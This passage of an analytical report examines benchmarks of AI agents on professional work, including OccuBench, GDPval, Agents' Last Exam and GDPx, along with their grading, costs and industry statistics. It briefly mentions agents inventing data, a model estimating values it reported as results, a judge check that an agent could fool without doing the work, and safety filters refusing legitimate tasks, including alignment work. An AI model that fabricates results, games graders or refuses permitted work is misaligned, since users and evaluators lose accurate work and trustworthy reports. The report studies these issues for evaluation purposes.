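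By combining 100 environments, Yu and colleagues obtained 51,566 candidate tasks, using an average of about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to construct each one. This average makes the method look more efficient than it is, because it excludes the tokens needed to turn candidates into finished tasks and test them. Building each environment took about 2.1 million tokens, slightly more than the 1.8 million for EnvScaler, so the saving comes from reusing each environment in many combinations.

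In a quality check of 100 tasks, every reference solution ran and passed. This was almost certain, because the pipeline had already removed tasks whose reference solutions failed. Tests on a subset of tasks were more informative. Leaving out a required step always prevented full marks, while changing the order of harmless queries did not.

### Executable and simulated environments compared

| | Existing software | Generated program | Language model simulator |
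|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for a new field | A free program and suitable data | A description of the system | A description of the workplace |
| Where the state is | In the software's own files | In a database or program memory | In the conversation |
| Response to an unforeseen action | Whatever the software does | Usually an error | An improvised response |
| Main weakness in realism | Lacks an organisation's own settings and records | Simplified rules, invented records | Invented facts, inconsistent responses |

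A simulator is probably the cheapest to set up, since nobody has to write or debug code. But it needs a model call for every tool call, or about 16 per attempt in OccuBench, while a program costs almost nothing to run once it exists. The programs are also cheap enough to generate that cost is no longer a strong reason to prefer a simulator. Existing software takes more work per field and is an option only where a suitable program already exists.

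Executable environments have a clear advantage in consistency. Their programs can contain errors, but each error affects every agent that makes the same call, and researchers can find it and fix it permanently.

Song and colleagues compare real, simulated and programmed environments on five properties, which include consistency and stability but not realism, and give programmed ones full marks on all five. They acknowledge elsewhere that a model's representation of a business may differ from a real one, and that their programs have no delays, network problems or realistic error patterns. Their environments average fewer than five rules each, while the ServiceNow installation in *World of Workflows* had more than 4,000.

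A generated program can also be consistently wrong. If a model misunderstands how customs officers select shipments for inspection, it will make the same mistake whether it simulates the customs system itself or writes code to simulate it. The code is much easier to correct, though, because a customs officer could check five written rules in a few minutes. Using real data also helps. *Agent-World* fills its databases with information from the web, but that doesn't work for confidential records.

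As with simulators, successful training in an environment is weak evidence that the environment is realistic. After training in AgentMercury's environments, a small Qwen model improved from 12.3% to 15.7% on a benchmark of office workflows. It improved far more on a mathematics competition, from 45.9% to 56.0%, so much of what it learned may have had little to do with business.

### Work that still needs a simulator

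Many of OccuBench's scenarios could run as programs. A program for the delivery vehicle scenario would need a battery level, a location, a list of packages and a formula for how much charge each trip uses. A log of the battery level would show whether it ever fell below 15%.

Conversation is much harder to program. Yu and colleagues use code for their business systems, but a language model writes the user's replies in tasks that require talking to the user. Taking a patient's history, negotiating with a supplier or persuading a reluctant source to confirm a story is mostly conversation, so a test of this work needs a model or a person to play the other side.

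Emergencies are difficult for a similar reason. An agent evacuating a prison could ask a neighbouring town for school buses or put two rival groups in separate convoys. A program would reject any order its author hadn't foreseen, while a simulator can at least produce a plausible reply. Simulation is also the only quick option for physical processes that nobody has modelled in a usable form. An engineer could work out how much ammonia rises when someone mixes the water in a fish farm, but until someone does, the environment has to rely on a language model's guess.

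Even in these cases, code can handle part of the work. In the prison evacuation, a program could track the prisoners, buses and seats, while a language model plays the guards and drivers. The model might still invent an unrealistic excuse for a late driver, but the program would prevent the agent from putting 60 prisoners on a bus with 40 seats.

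## Collecting tasks from professionals' own work

Simulators and generated programs depend on a language model's description of a job. A project that a professional has already completed is better evidence of what the job involves, because somebody needed the work done, and the request, the files and the result all exist. Grading such work is hard, since two competent people rarely produce the same report or drawing. Five benchmarks made with professionals handle grading differently. In autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 12% on one and 73.5% on another.

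### Comparisons with a professional's version

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Each of its 1,320 tasks is based on work that an expert in the occupation produced. The agent gets a request and reference files and has to deliver a finished piece of work. Experts compare this with a professional's version, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one.

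An agent as good as the professionals would win about half of these comparisons. According to *GDPVAL* (2025), a blog review of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win rate at launch, 47.6%. Counting ties as wins can change such a figure substantially. Suppose the experts prefer the agent's version in 35 of 100 comparisons, prefer the professional's in 50 and see no difference in 15. The agent scores 35% if only wins count and 50% if ties count too.

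Others have since used GDPval's 220 public tasks to compare models with each other. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, the chance that it wins a comparison is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Claude Opus 4.6 was rated nearly 150 points above GPT-5.2, which gives it about a 70% chance of winning a head-to-head comparison. The gap would be the same whether both models were far worse than the professionals or better than them, so these ratings can't replace the original comparison with the professionals' work.

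The Remote Labor Index also uses people as judges, but its tasks are projects that clients paid freelancers to do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), with about 250 projects from the marketplace Upwork. An agent succeeds if its result is at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%.

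In thirteen months, the number of projects on which agents matched the freelancer rose from about six to about a hundred, out of about 250. With that many projects, a score near 40% has a standard error of roughly three points, so chance can't explain either the rise or Fable 5.2's lead.

### Rubrics for bankers, consultants and lawyers

Comparing every deliverable by hand is slow. *APEX-Agents* (2026) instead uses a language model to grade each result against a written rubric. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers created its 480 tasks, which require the agent to navigate a project's files and office applications. The main score is the share of tasks that the agent passes on a single attempt.

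Gemini 3 Flash came first at launch, with 24.0%. On the current leaderboard, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 has 73.5%, each with a margin of error of nearly five points. The leaderboard uses version 1.1 of the benchmark, so part of the increase may come from changes to the tasks or the grading. The original release also included every rubric and model answer, so a developer could have trained on them, deliberately or not.

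### From a finished project to a test

Sun and colleagues designed Agents' Last Exam, published in June 2026, to use experts' real projects but grade the results with scripts. Each task must resemble professional practice, take an expert substantial time and have a result that a script can check. "Apply a color filter" in a video editor would be too small a task, but moving a running cheetah into footage of a different race would be accepted. That task involves tracking, cutting out, compositing and colour matching.

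Each task goes through five gates:

1. **Recruitment.** An advisory committee of practitioners helps to find experts across the 55 subdomains.
2. **Submission.** An expert uploads a past project that took days or weeks, with the input files, the software, the expected result and a way to evaluate it.
3. **First review.** Reviewers accept the proposal or ask for revisions, much as a conference does with papers.
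4. **Implementation.** Engineers set up a virtual machine with the software, write the scoring code and do a trial run. If something is missing, they go back to the expert.
5. **Final check.** A committee of experts checks that the reference result is right, that the scoring is neither too narrow nor too lenient, and that the agent has enough information.

The benchmark has 1,490 task instances, but 323 of them had not cleared the final check when the paper came out. Of the rest, 150 are public and 1,017 are private. One workflow can supply many instances, so there are fewer separate projects than instances. For example, a workflow about milling metal parts has 18 instances, each with a different part.

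### A gate before the score

The milling workflow shows how most of the scoring works. The agent has to plan the path of a cutting tool so that a machine produces the right shape. The first step in scoring is the gate, in which a script uses PowerMill, a commercial program for this work, to check whether the tool would collide with anything or gouge the part. If it would, the score is zero.

If the plan passes, the script simulates the cutting, takes 10,000 points on the surface of the finished part and measures how far each is from the expert's version:

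score = 0.70 × f(0.3 mm) + 0.30 × f(2.0 mm)

Here f(d) is the share of points within distance d. If 8,000 of 10,000 points are within 0.3 mm and 9,500 are within 2 mm, the score is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.845. A rough part with 3,000 points within 0.3 mm and 9,900 within 2 mm scores 0.507. A plan that produces a perfect shape but drives the tool into a clamp scores zero.

The 0.845 counts towards the agent's mean score but not its pass rate, because a pass requires full credit.

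Some required checks are harder to justify. In a music task, the agent had to turn a recording of an orchestral piece into a printable score, a MIDI file and a screenshot of the notation software. Claude Opus 4.7 exported the MIDI file, but the evaluation could not confirm the other two, so it gave the model a zero without checking the notes. The missing printable score is a real failure, but a client would have little use for the screenshot.

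Close numerical checks can expose incomplete work that someone reading the results file might miss. One task required the agent to simulate plastic injection moulding and report pressures, forces and times within 1% of a hidden reference. Claude Opus 4.7 set up the simulation properly but estimated some of the values instead of taking them from completed results, and scored 0.476.

### Results at launch and since

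Sun and colleagues divide the public tasks into tiers. Near-Term has tasks that the best agents could partly do at launch, Full-Spectrum has at least one task from every subdomain, and Last-Exam has the hardest tasks. The table gives pass rates for selected agents and the model fees for one set of attempts.

| Agent | Near-Term (67 tasks) | Full-Spectrum (55) | Last-Exam (38) | Overall | Total cost |
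|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% | $570 |
| ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 23.0% | $326 |
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 22.0% | $2,402 |
| Cursor with Composer 2.5 | 34.3% | 18.2% | 0.0% | 20.4% | $87 |
| Grok CLI with Grok 4.3 | 9.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 6.6% | $296 |

No agent completed more than one task (2.6%) on the hardest tier. Codex had a mean score of 11.2% there, so agents were completing parts of the work.

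Sun and colleagues put the cost of one attempt by a leading agent at $3 to $10, but the totals in the table range from about 50 cents per task for Composer 2.5 to $15 for Fable 5. Spending more did not reliably improve results. ALE-Claw, a simple harness the researchers wrote, did slightly better than Claude Code with Fable 5 at less than a seventh of the cost.

They also used language models to sort the failures of Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and concluded that the main bottleneck is lack of field knowledge. Their breakdown only modestly supports this conclusion. Knowledge gaps account for 25% of the failures they could classify, fewer than the 30% in which the agent chose a wrong strategy. In another 17%, the agent stopped early or left something out. They also told the models to choose a knowledge gap whenever an expert would have avoided the mistake, which probably makes that category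 larger.

Newer models do better. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page, from one of the benchmark's funders, gives these results:

| Agent | Pass rate | Mean score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 63.2% | $1,340 |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 59.3% | $1,100 |
| Codex with GPT-6 Sol | 32.2% | 56.5% | $318 |

The page is undated and Snorkel AI has archived it, so higher scores may exist by now. It lists 147 public tasks, but the pass rates match whole numbers of tasks out of 152, the size of the public set in June. The scores are therefore probably comparable with the launch results. Later scores may not be, because Snorkel AI says version 1.1 has 122 reference tasks.

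Opus 5.5 cost about $9 per attempt, or $23 for each task it passed, which is very little for a project that took an expert days. But a customer wouldn't have the hidden reference to check against, so they would have to pay someone to find out which 38% of the results were right.

### GDPx and the most valuable fields

SemiAnalysis released *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) in November 2026. It has 206 tasks, made with 14 specialised data companies, in 11 domains from finance and law to chip design and materials science. Kan, Megalaa and Patel argue against choosing fields by their share of GDP or from the O*NET taxonomy. They expect most of the early revenue from AI to come from work that justifies the price of the strongest models, so they left out government, real estate and insurance.

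At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. That record lasted less than a month. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%.

Safety filters lower some of these scores because they can stop a model from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without those domains and consider either ranking defensible. The full ranking is more useful to a company choosing a model, since a refusal is as useless to it as a wrong answer, but the second is a better measure of what a model is able to do.

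### Why one model scores 12% and 73.5%

Claude Opus 5.5 has a published score on four of the five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents, version 1.1 | 73.5% | Passing the rubric on one attempt |
| Agents' Last Exam | 38.2% | Full credit |
| Remote Labor Index | about 21% | Work at least as good as the freelancer's |
| GDPx | 12.0% | Depends on the domain |

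The harnesses and settings differ, but not by enough to produce a sixfold range.

The choice of tasks probably matters most. Kan and colleagues discuss the difficulty of writing tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time. If that is the aim, a low score mainly shows that the designers succeeded. Agents' Last Exam reports its tiers separately, which makes the effect of selection easy to see. At launch, Codex would have scored about 30% on a version with four Near-Term tasks for every Last-Exam task, and about 8% with the proportions reversed.

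The pass rule also has a large effect on results. Opus 5.5's mean score on Agents' Last Exam is 25 points higher than its pass rate on the same attempts. If a task has m requirements and an agent meets each one independently with probability q, it meets all of them with probability q^m. At 95% per requirement, the agent passes 77% of tasks with five requirements and 51% of those with thirteen. Real errors tend to occur together, which makes the drop smaller.

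A single strict requirement can greatly lower a benchmark's pass rate. Koc and colleagues report that 518 of the 846 attempts at ShellBench's restaurant task failed solely because they did not name the right source files. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%. Whether the requirement is fair depends on what the user needs. An auditor might insist on it, but most people choosing a restaurant would not care which files the answer came from.

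GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare an agent's work with a person's, so an agent may make mistakes and still match a freelancer whose work contains similar ones. In Agents' Last Exam, one mistake can prevent a pass, regardless of how many a typical professional would make. Researchers could make such scores easier to interpret by having other professionals attempt the same tasks, since even experts might not get full credit on all of them.

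Task length doesn't explain the order in the table, although longer tasks leave more room for error. Sun and colleagues estimate that the work takes people hours to days in the Remote Labor Index and hours to weeks in their own benchmark, yet Opus 5.5 does better on theirs. Running out of time also explains little, since only 3.8% of the launch attempts at Agents' Last Exam reached the five-hour limit.

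Ordinary grading errors are also too small to account for the range. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 5% of failures and wrongly fails 5% of successes. A true success rate of 12% would appear as 15.8%, and a true rate of 75% would appear as 72.5%. But in the first case, more than a quarter of the recorded passes would be mistakes, so passes on a hard benchmark need to be checked particularly strictly.

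The harness usually matters less than the model, though not among the leading models in ShellBench. Sun and colleagues found that changing the model within one harness moved the pass rate by up to 16.8 points, while changing the harness moved it by 4.9 points with GPT-5.5 and 7.2 with Claude Opus 4.7. The 16.8-point figure is larger because the comparison includes some weak models. Among the five best models in ShellBench, Koc and colleagues found a typical spread of 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses. A company choosing among the leading models should probably test harnesses as well.

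### People, models and scripts as graders

Human experts can judge almost anything a professional produces, including whether a report is persuasive or a drawing looks right. But they are expensive, and each new model needs another round of grading, perhaps by stricter or more lenient graders. An expert who sees only the finished report may also miss that the agent invented some of its data, as agents did in the study of human and AI workers by Wang, Shao and colleagues.

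A model judge is cheap and can apply the same rubric to thousands of attempts. Sun and colleagues mostly avoid such judges, mainly because a new version of the judge could change the ranking of the agents and because asking generally whether the work looks right doesn't separate correct results from nearly correct ones. The second objection fits what Im found with τ²-bench, where the judge passed conversations in which the agent was polite but broke the policy.

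In Gym-Anything, a model judge agreed with people more often when it used a checklist than when it gave a single overall verdict. Agents' Last Exam relies on a model judge for 6.8% of its workflows and also asks it narrow questions, such as whether a texture has obvious seams. Some of these questions make the judge easy to fool. To check that an agent built a game with RPG Maker XP, the judge looks for an orange circle in the corner of the game's window, which an agent could put there without using the program.

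Scripts grade the other 93.2%. They apply the same standard every time, and anyone with the agent's files can rerun them at no cost. But a script can only check for what its author anticipated. In one radiology task, two readers have each marked an abnormality on nine chest X-rays, and the agent has to decide which reader is right. The script accepts only the choice that agrees with a hidden reference, so a radiologist with good reason to side with the other reader would fail that case.

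Scripted grading also limits which work gets into the benchmark. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because a script can't check whether the design is good, but they would accept reproducing an existing game because a script can compare the copy with the original. Game designers are mostly paid for original design. An architect's first sketch or a lawyer's advice on whether to settle would pose the same problem. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval can include such work more easily because people grade it.

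For most professions, it seems best to have scripts check the figures and the required files, and to have experts judge the rest for a sample of the attempts.

### Cost, contamination and reach

Real projects are expensive to turn into tests. Agents' Last Exam drew on more than 250 experts, as well as the engineers who built the environments. At $3 to $10 per attempt, running an agent once on all 1,167 finished instances would cost between $3,500 and $11,700. Sun and colleagues repeated the runs for only some agents because of the expense. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by six tasks, so a second run could plausibly reverse their order.

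Several tasks still use commercial programs such as PowerMill, so anyone who sets them up independently may need a licence. About a third of the public tasks have a graphical program as their main tool, but agents often wrote scripts instead of using it. A good result therefore doesn't necessarily show that the agent can use the software a firm relies on.

Publishing real tasks lets others check them, but their answers can then get into training data. Sun and colleagues released only a tenth of their tasks and plan to replace them regularly with others from the private pool. But the public tasks include the entire Last-Exam tier, so developers can study the tasks that Sun and colleagues expect to stay hard the longest. With Claude Opus 4.7, pass rates by field on the public tasks correlated at 0.89 with those on the full pool. This supports using the public set as a sample, but it can't rule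 out contamination in later models. Contamination would be a concern if a future model improved much more on the public tasks than on private ones of similar difficulty.

The largest limitation is that some professionals can't hand over their work. Upwork clients have already chosen to send a project to a stranger, and consultants can often disguise a client's name, but triage nurses and customs officers work with records they can't share.

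Even if patient records weren't confidential, much of a nurse's work would leave no document to collect. The decision to see one patient before another depends on the nurse's questions, the patients' answers and who arrived in the meantime. A saved record would show only what happened after the nurse's choice, so testing an agent that chose differently would require an environment that could respond to its choice.

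## What scores by industry show

Hu and colleagues broke down the OccuBench results of 15 models by industry and concluded that each model has its own pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Most of the evidence for this is weak because each industry has so few tasks. The differences between industries seem more reliable, since some are harder for all of the models, but these differences could have several explanations.

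### Results for 15 models

The table shows completion rates for the five best models, together with the average for all 15.

| Industry | Tasks (inferred) | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen 3.5 Plus | DeepSeek V3.2 | Average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 63 | 86% | 73% | 78% | 70% | 78% | 71% |
| Public service | 25 | 84% | 72% | 68% | 76% | 72% | 70% |
| Technology | 50 | 80% | 78% | 68% | 74% | 74% | 69% |
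| Healthcare | 21 | 76% | 62% | 76% | 81% | 71% | 67% |
| Industrial | 55 | 85% | 73% | 73% | 71% | 69% | 65% |
| Science | 16 | 94% | 81% | 62% | 69% | 62% | 64% |
| Commerce | 36 | 67% | 75% | 53% | 81% | 67% | 63% |
| Agriculture | 31 | 84% | 68% | 74% | 77% | 65% | 62% |
| Education | 32 | 77% | 84% | 75% | 56% | 66% | 59% |
| Transport | 53 | 72% | 60% | 77% | 55% | 64% | 57% |
| All | 382 | 79.6% | 72.3% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 69.6% | 64.9% |

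GPT-5.2 came first overall and in six of the ten industries, but in commerce it scored 14 points lower than Qwen 3.5 Plus. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in transport, 77%, and one of the worst in commerce, 53%. The ten models not shown scored between 53.4% and 65.2% overall. Kimi K2.5, one of those ten, tied with Qwen 3.5 Plus for first place in healthcare.

The paper doesn't state the number of tasks in each industry, but it can be inferred from the percentages. In healthcare, for example, every score matches a whole number of tasks out of 21. The inferred numbers add up to 382, and using them to convert the percentages back into tasks gives the exact overall scores of 14 models. GPT-5.2 is the exception, since no whole number of tasks out of 32 gives its 77% in education. One of its attempts there may be missing.

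Newer models have replaced all 15, and there seem to be no published OccuBench results for the current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to what agents can do today. The more lasting question is whether a table like this can show that one model suits hospitals and another suits ports.

### Size, generation and reasoning effort

Hu and colleagues also compared models from the same family. The larger model usually did better:

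- Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 11.0 points.
- Qwen 3.5 Plus beat Qwen 3.5 Flash by 10.2.
- Claude Opus 4.6 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 7.1.
- Claude Opus 4.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only 0.3.

Newer generations mostly scored higher too. Claude Opus scored 61.3% in version 4, 65.2% in version 4.5 and 71.5% in version 4.6. Claude Sonnet rose from 53.4% to 64.9%, then fell slightly to 64.4%.

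Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts, had the largest effect. GPT-5.2 completed 54.7% of tasks with reasoning turned off and 82.2% at the highest setting. That difference of about 105 tasks is slightly larger than the gap between the best and worst of the 15 models. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 would have ranked 13th instead of first.

Claude Opus 4.6 gained much less, rising from 70.2% at low effort to 73.8% at maximum. The difference is little more than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Hu and colleagues say that size, generation and effort "consistently" improve performance, but that is slightly too strong given this result and the two flat comparisons within the Claude family.

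### Whether each model has its own profile

Hu and colleagues describe Gemini 3.1 Pro as strong in knowledge-intensive fields, Claude Opus 4.6 in operational ones and Qwen 3.5 Plus in consumer-facing ones. They advise organisations to choose a model based on its results in their own industry.

In healthcare, Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 62%, or 17 and 13 of 21 tasks. A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. For a score p on n tasks, the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is:

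(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, this is a 95% interval:

| Result | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus, healthcare | 17 of 21 | 60–92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, healthcare | 13 of 21 | 41–79% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus, commerce | 29 of 36 | 65–90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, commerce | 19 of 36 | 37–68% |

The healthcare intervals overlap heavily. If the two models were equally good, a gap of at least four tasks would occur 31% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. The commerce intervals barely overlap, and a gap of ten tasks would occur about 2% of the time. On its own, that would usually count as evidence of a real difference.

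Fisher's test assumes that the two sets of results came from separate tasks, but both models attempted the same ones. A paired test, such as McNemar's, accounts for this by counting only the tasks that one model passed and the other failed. If the models were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that passed.

Qwen 3.5 Plus passed ten more commerce tasks than Claude Opus 4.6. If the two models were equally good, the probability of a gap at least this large would depend on how many tasks only one of them passed. If Qwen passed everything that Claude passed, Qwen alone passed ten tasks and Claude alone passed none, and the probability is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or 0.2%. If the models disagreed as often as their scores allow, Qwen alone passed 17 tasks and Claude alone passed 7, and the probability is 6.4%. The paper gives only percentages, so the true figure could be anywhere between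 these. In healthcare, the same probability must be between 12.5% and 39%, so that gap would be unconvincing even with results for individual tasks.

### How many differences chance would produce

Another problem with the commerce result is that it was picked from a large table. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, so ten industries allow 1,050 comparisons. If all the models were equally good, about 50 comparisons would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

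The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05 / 1,050, or about 0.005%. The commerce gap fails this test even with the most favourable paired result. With unpaired tests, the only comparison that passes is in education, where Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 27 of 32 tasks and MiniMax M2.7 completed 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scores 18 points higher overall, so much of that gap is not specific to education.

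The correction is strict, but it is needed here because nobody chose these comparisons before seeing the scores. A company that had decided in advance to compare two models in commerce wouldn't need it.

Overall scores are more reliable because they use all 382 tasks. GPT-5.2's lead over each model in sixth place or lower is still statistically significant after correcting for comparisons among 105 pairs of models. Its leads over the models in second through fifth place are not significant after that correction, though a paired test might find that they are.

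The scores don't firmly establish that no model dominates, because GPT-5.2 could easily have lost first place in four of the ten industries even if it were better than the other models in all of them. Suppose its true success rate was 80% in every industry and each of its four closest rivals had a rate of 70%. At least one rival would still beat it on the 21 healthcare tasks about 40% of the time, and it would lose first place in about three of the ten industries on average. Healthcare was one of the four it actually lost, by a single task.

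A profile also implies that one model is better than another in one industry and worse in a different one. In one of the sharpest examples, Claude Opus 4.6 is 23 points ahead of Qwen 3.5 Plus in transport and 28 behind in commerce, a swing of about 50 points. The probability of a swing this large arising by chance is about 0.03% in a single comparison, but 105 pairs of models and 45 pairs of industries give 4,725 comparisons, so we would expect chance to produce about one swing this unlikely.

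### Testing the whole table

It is also possible to test all the profiles together. Without profiles, a model's score in an industry should depend only on how good the model is and how hard the industry is:

expected score = model's overall score + industry's average − overall average

For Claude Opus 4.6 in commerce, this gives 71.5 + 63.0 − 64.9 = 69.6%, compared with an actual 52.8%. The chi-square statistic adds up such gaps over all 150 combinations of model and industry, weighting each by the number of tasks:

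χ² = Σ n × (actual − expected)² / (expected × (1 − expected))

The total is about 105. If there were no profiles and every result were independent, it would average (15 − 1) × (10 − 1) = 126, so the table is slightly more uniform than expected under those assumptions. Only three of the 150 scores are more than two standard errors from their expected values, compared with the four or five that chance would produce. These three are Gemini 3.1 Pro's score in education and Claude Opus 4.6's scores in commerce and in transport, all of which Hu and colleagues highlight.

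Some profiles may still be real, because the figure of 126 assumes that all the tasks within an industry are equally hard. If some tasks are easy for every model and others are hard for every model, scores vary less by chance, and the total should be lower. If half the tasks had a 90% success rate and half had 40%, the total from chance alone would average about 91, and 105 would still be unremarkable. With rates of 95% and 35%, it would average about 76, and 105 would be good evidence that some profiles are real. Publishing the results for individual tasks would settle this.

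If a model's speciality comes from its company's training data, the company's other models should share it. The two Qwen models show some similarity. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 59.7% overall but 67% in commerce and 76% in healthcare, both well above the scores expected for a model of its ability. The two Gemini models don't show this similarity. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84% in education, while Flash-Lite scored 53%, slightly below its expected score.

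Hu and colleagues suggest that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus may have benefited from Chinese-language training data about consumer goods and farming. Results from other Chinese companies' models offer little support for this. On average, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.7 did about as well as expected in commerce and slightly worse than expected in agriculture. However, their training data may differ from Alibaba's.

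Some of the other profiles come from reading raw percentages without allowing for how hard each industry is. Hu and colleagues say that Kimi K2.5 struggles in transport, where it scored 57%. That is the average for all 15 models, and almost exactly what one would expect from Kimi K2.5. The description of Gemini 3.1 Pro as strong in knowledge-intensive fields also leaves out its 62% in healthcare, a field that also depends on knowledge.

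### What it would take to find a profile

An unpaired comparison needs about 290 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 80% and 70%. OccuBench averages 38 tasks per industry. A version that could detect such a difference in each of ten industries would need about 2,900 tasks, and more if it compared many models. Using paired tests or running every task several times would reduce the number, but repeated runs can't make up for having only a few kinds of task.

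A company choosing between two models would learn more from testing them on a few hundred of its own tasks than from their OccuBench scores for its industry. If it has no such tasks, the overall score is probably a better guide than the industry score, which adds some relevant information but a lot of noise.

Current models may differ more clearly from one another, though perhaps more by type of work than by industry. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page gives results for GDP.xlsx, a benchmark of professional work in spreadsheets ranging from financial models to laboratory results. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 38.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 30.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 23.1%. On the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Claude Opus 5.5.

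This isn't a clean comparison because the Fable versions and the settings differ. But a reversal of that size would matter to both an accountant and a scientist if they work mostly in spreadsheets, and averaging results by industry would obscure it.

### Why the industry averages are hard to compare

The differences between industries are more consistent than the differences between models' profiles. All 15 models did worse in transport than in business. Hu and colleagues also name these among the hardest and easiest industries, with averages of 56.2% and 70.1%. (They say that the averages cover all 15 models, but the figures match 14, without GPT-5.2.)

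All 15 models attempted the same tasks, so they don't provide 15 independent pieces of evidence. Averaging over them removes most of the luck in individual attempts, but not the luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. If the average pass rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 14-point gap between business and transport has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so it is probably real. The five-point gap between healthcare and agriculture has a standard error of about seven points, so it is very weak evidence of a real difference.

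The true uncertainty is larger because tasks in the same scenario resemble each other. Science has only four scenarios, compared with eight in education, so replacing the telescope scenario with one about laboratory work could change about a quarter of the science tasks.

A real gap in scores still may not mean that the work itself is harder, because OccuBench kept only tasks that its reference agent sometimes completed and sometimes failed. Take two industries in which this agent would complete very different shares of the original tasks:

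| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent always completes | 60% | 0% |
| Tasks it completes 60% of the time | 40% | 40% |
| Tasks it never completes | 0% | 60% |
| Success rate before filtering | 84% | 24% |
| Success rate after filtering | 60% | 60% |

Filtering out tasks that are too easy or too hard can make two industries look equally hard, even if the agent could do most of the work in one and little of it in the other. A small difference in the remaining tasks could even make the second industry look easier. Industry scores would be much easier to compare if benchmarks published how many tasks the filter removed from each industry for being too easy, and how many for being too hard.

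Public service has the second-highest average score, 70%. This may be because agents are nearly as ready to process permits as to audit expenses, or because the pipeline discarded the hardest permit tasks.

### The same question in Agents' Last Exam

Sun and colleagues report mean scores by field for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, averaged over several harnesses. Both models scored highest in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, at roughly 55–85%. Business and legal work came next at around 50–55%, and education was lowest, below 25%. They left out transport because it had too few tasks.

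The two models come from different companies but have similar profiles across industries. This fits the OccuBench table, where differences between industries are easier to detect than any model's speciality. Two models are too few to rule out that other models have specialities.

Agents score poorly on education tasks in both benchmarks. The benchmarks were built in very different ways, so a quirk of either one is less likely to explain the result. But "education" may not mean the same thing in both. OccuBench's category also includes culture, and one of its tasks is to corroborate a journalist's tip about altered school grades. An agent could fail that task because it investigates poorly, even if it would teach well.

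Agriculture ranks near the top in Agents' Last Exam but eighth out of ten in OccuBench. An agricultural project whose result a script can check may be mostly data analysis, whereas OccuBench's agricultural tasks include managing a fish farm and sending a drone to find a rhino. The type of task could easily affect scores more than the field does.

Agents' Last Exam has the same selection problem. Its public set has about 150 tasks across 13 fields, or fewer than 12 per field on average. A field with more than its share of tasks from the hardest tier would have a low score even if its work were no harder than that of other fields.

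Some evidence suggests that the differences between fields aren't just due to the small sample. Claude Opus 4.7 struggled in mostly the same fields on the public tasks as on the full pool, which is almost eight times as large. Its pass rates by field on the two sets correlated strongly, though the pool includes the public tasks, which raises the correlation a little. However, the experts may have chosen harder projects in some fields than in others.

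### Success on longer tasks

An agent's scores can also differ between fields only because the tasks differ in length. Suppose an agent completes 80% of short tasks and 40% of long ones in every field. It would score 70% in a field where three-quarters of the tasks are short, and 50% in a field where a quarter are short.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two by measuring the complexity of tasks across the benchmarks in their O*NET study. They took recordings of agents at work and grouped low-level actions, such as mouse clicks, into meaningful steps. Several clicks might become "adjust title fonts and sizes", which could be part of "edit layout and theme". They defined a task's complexity as the number of its smallest meaningful steps. When a language model compared pairs of tasks from adjacent complexity levels, it judged the task from the higher level more complex in 82.6% of cases.

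They then define an agent's autonomy as the highest complexity at which it reaches a chosen success rate H:

autonomy = max {k | SR(k) ≥ H}

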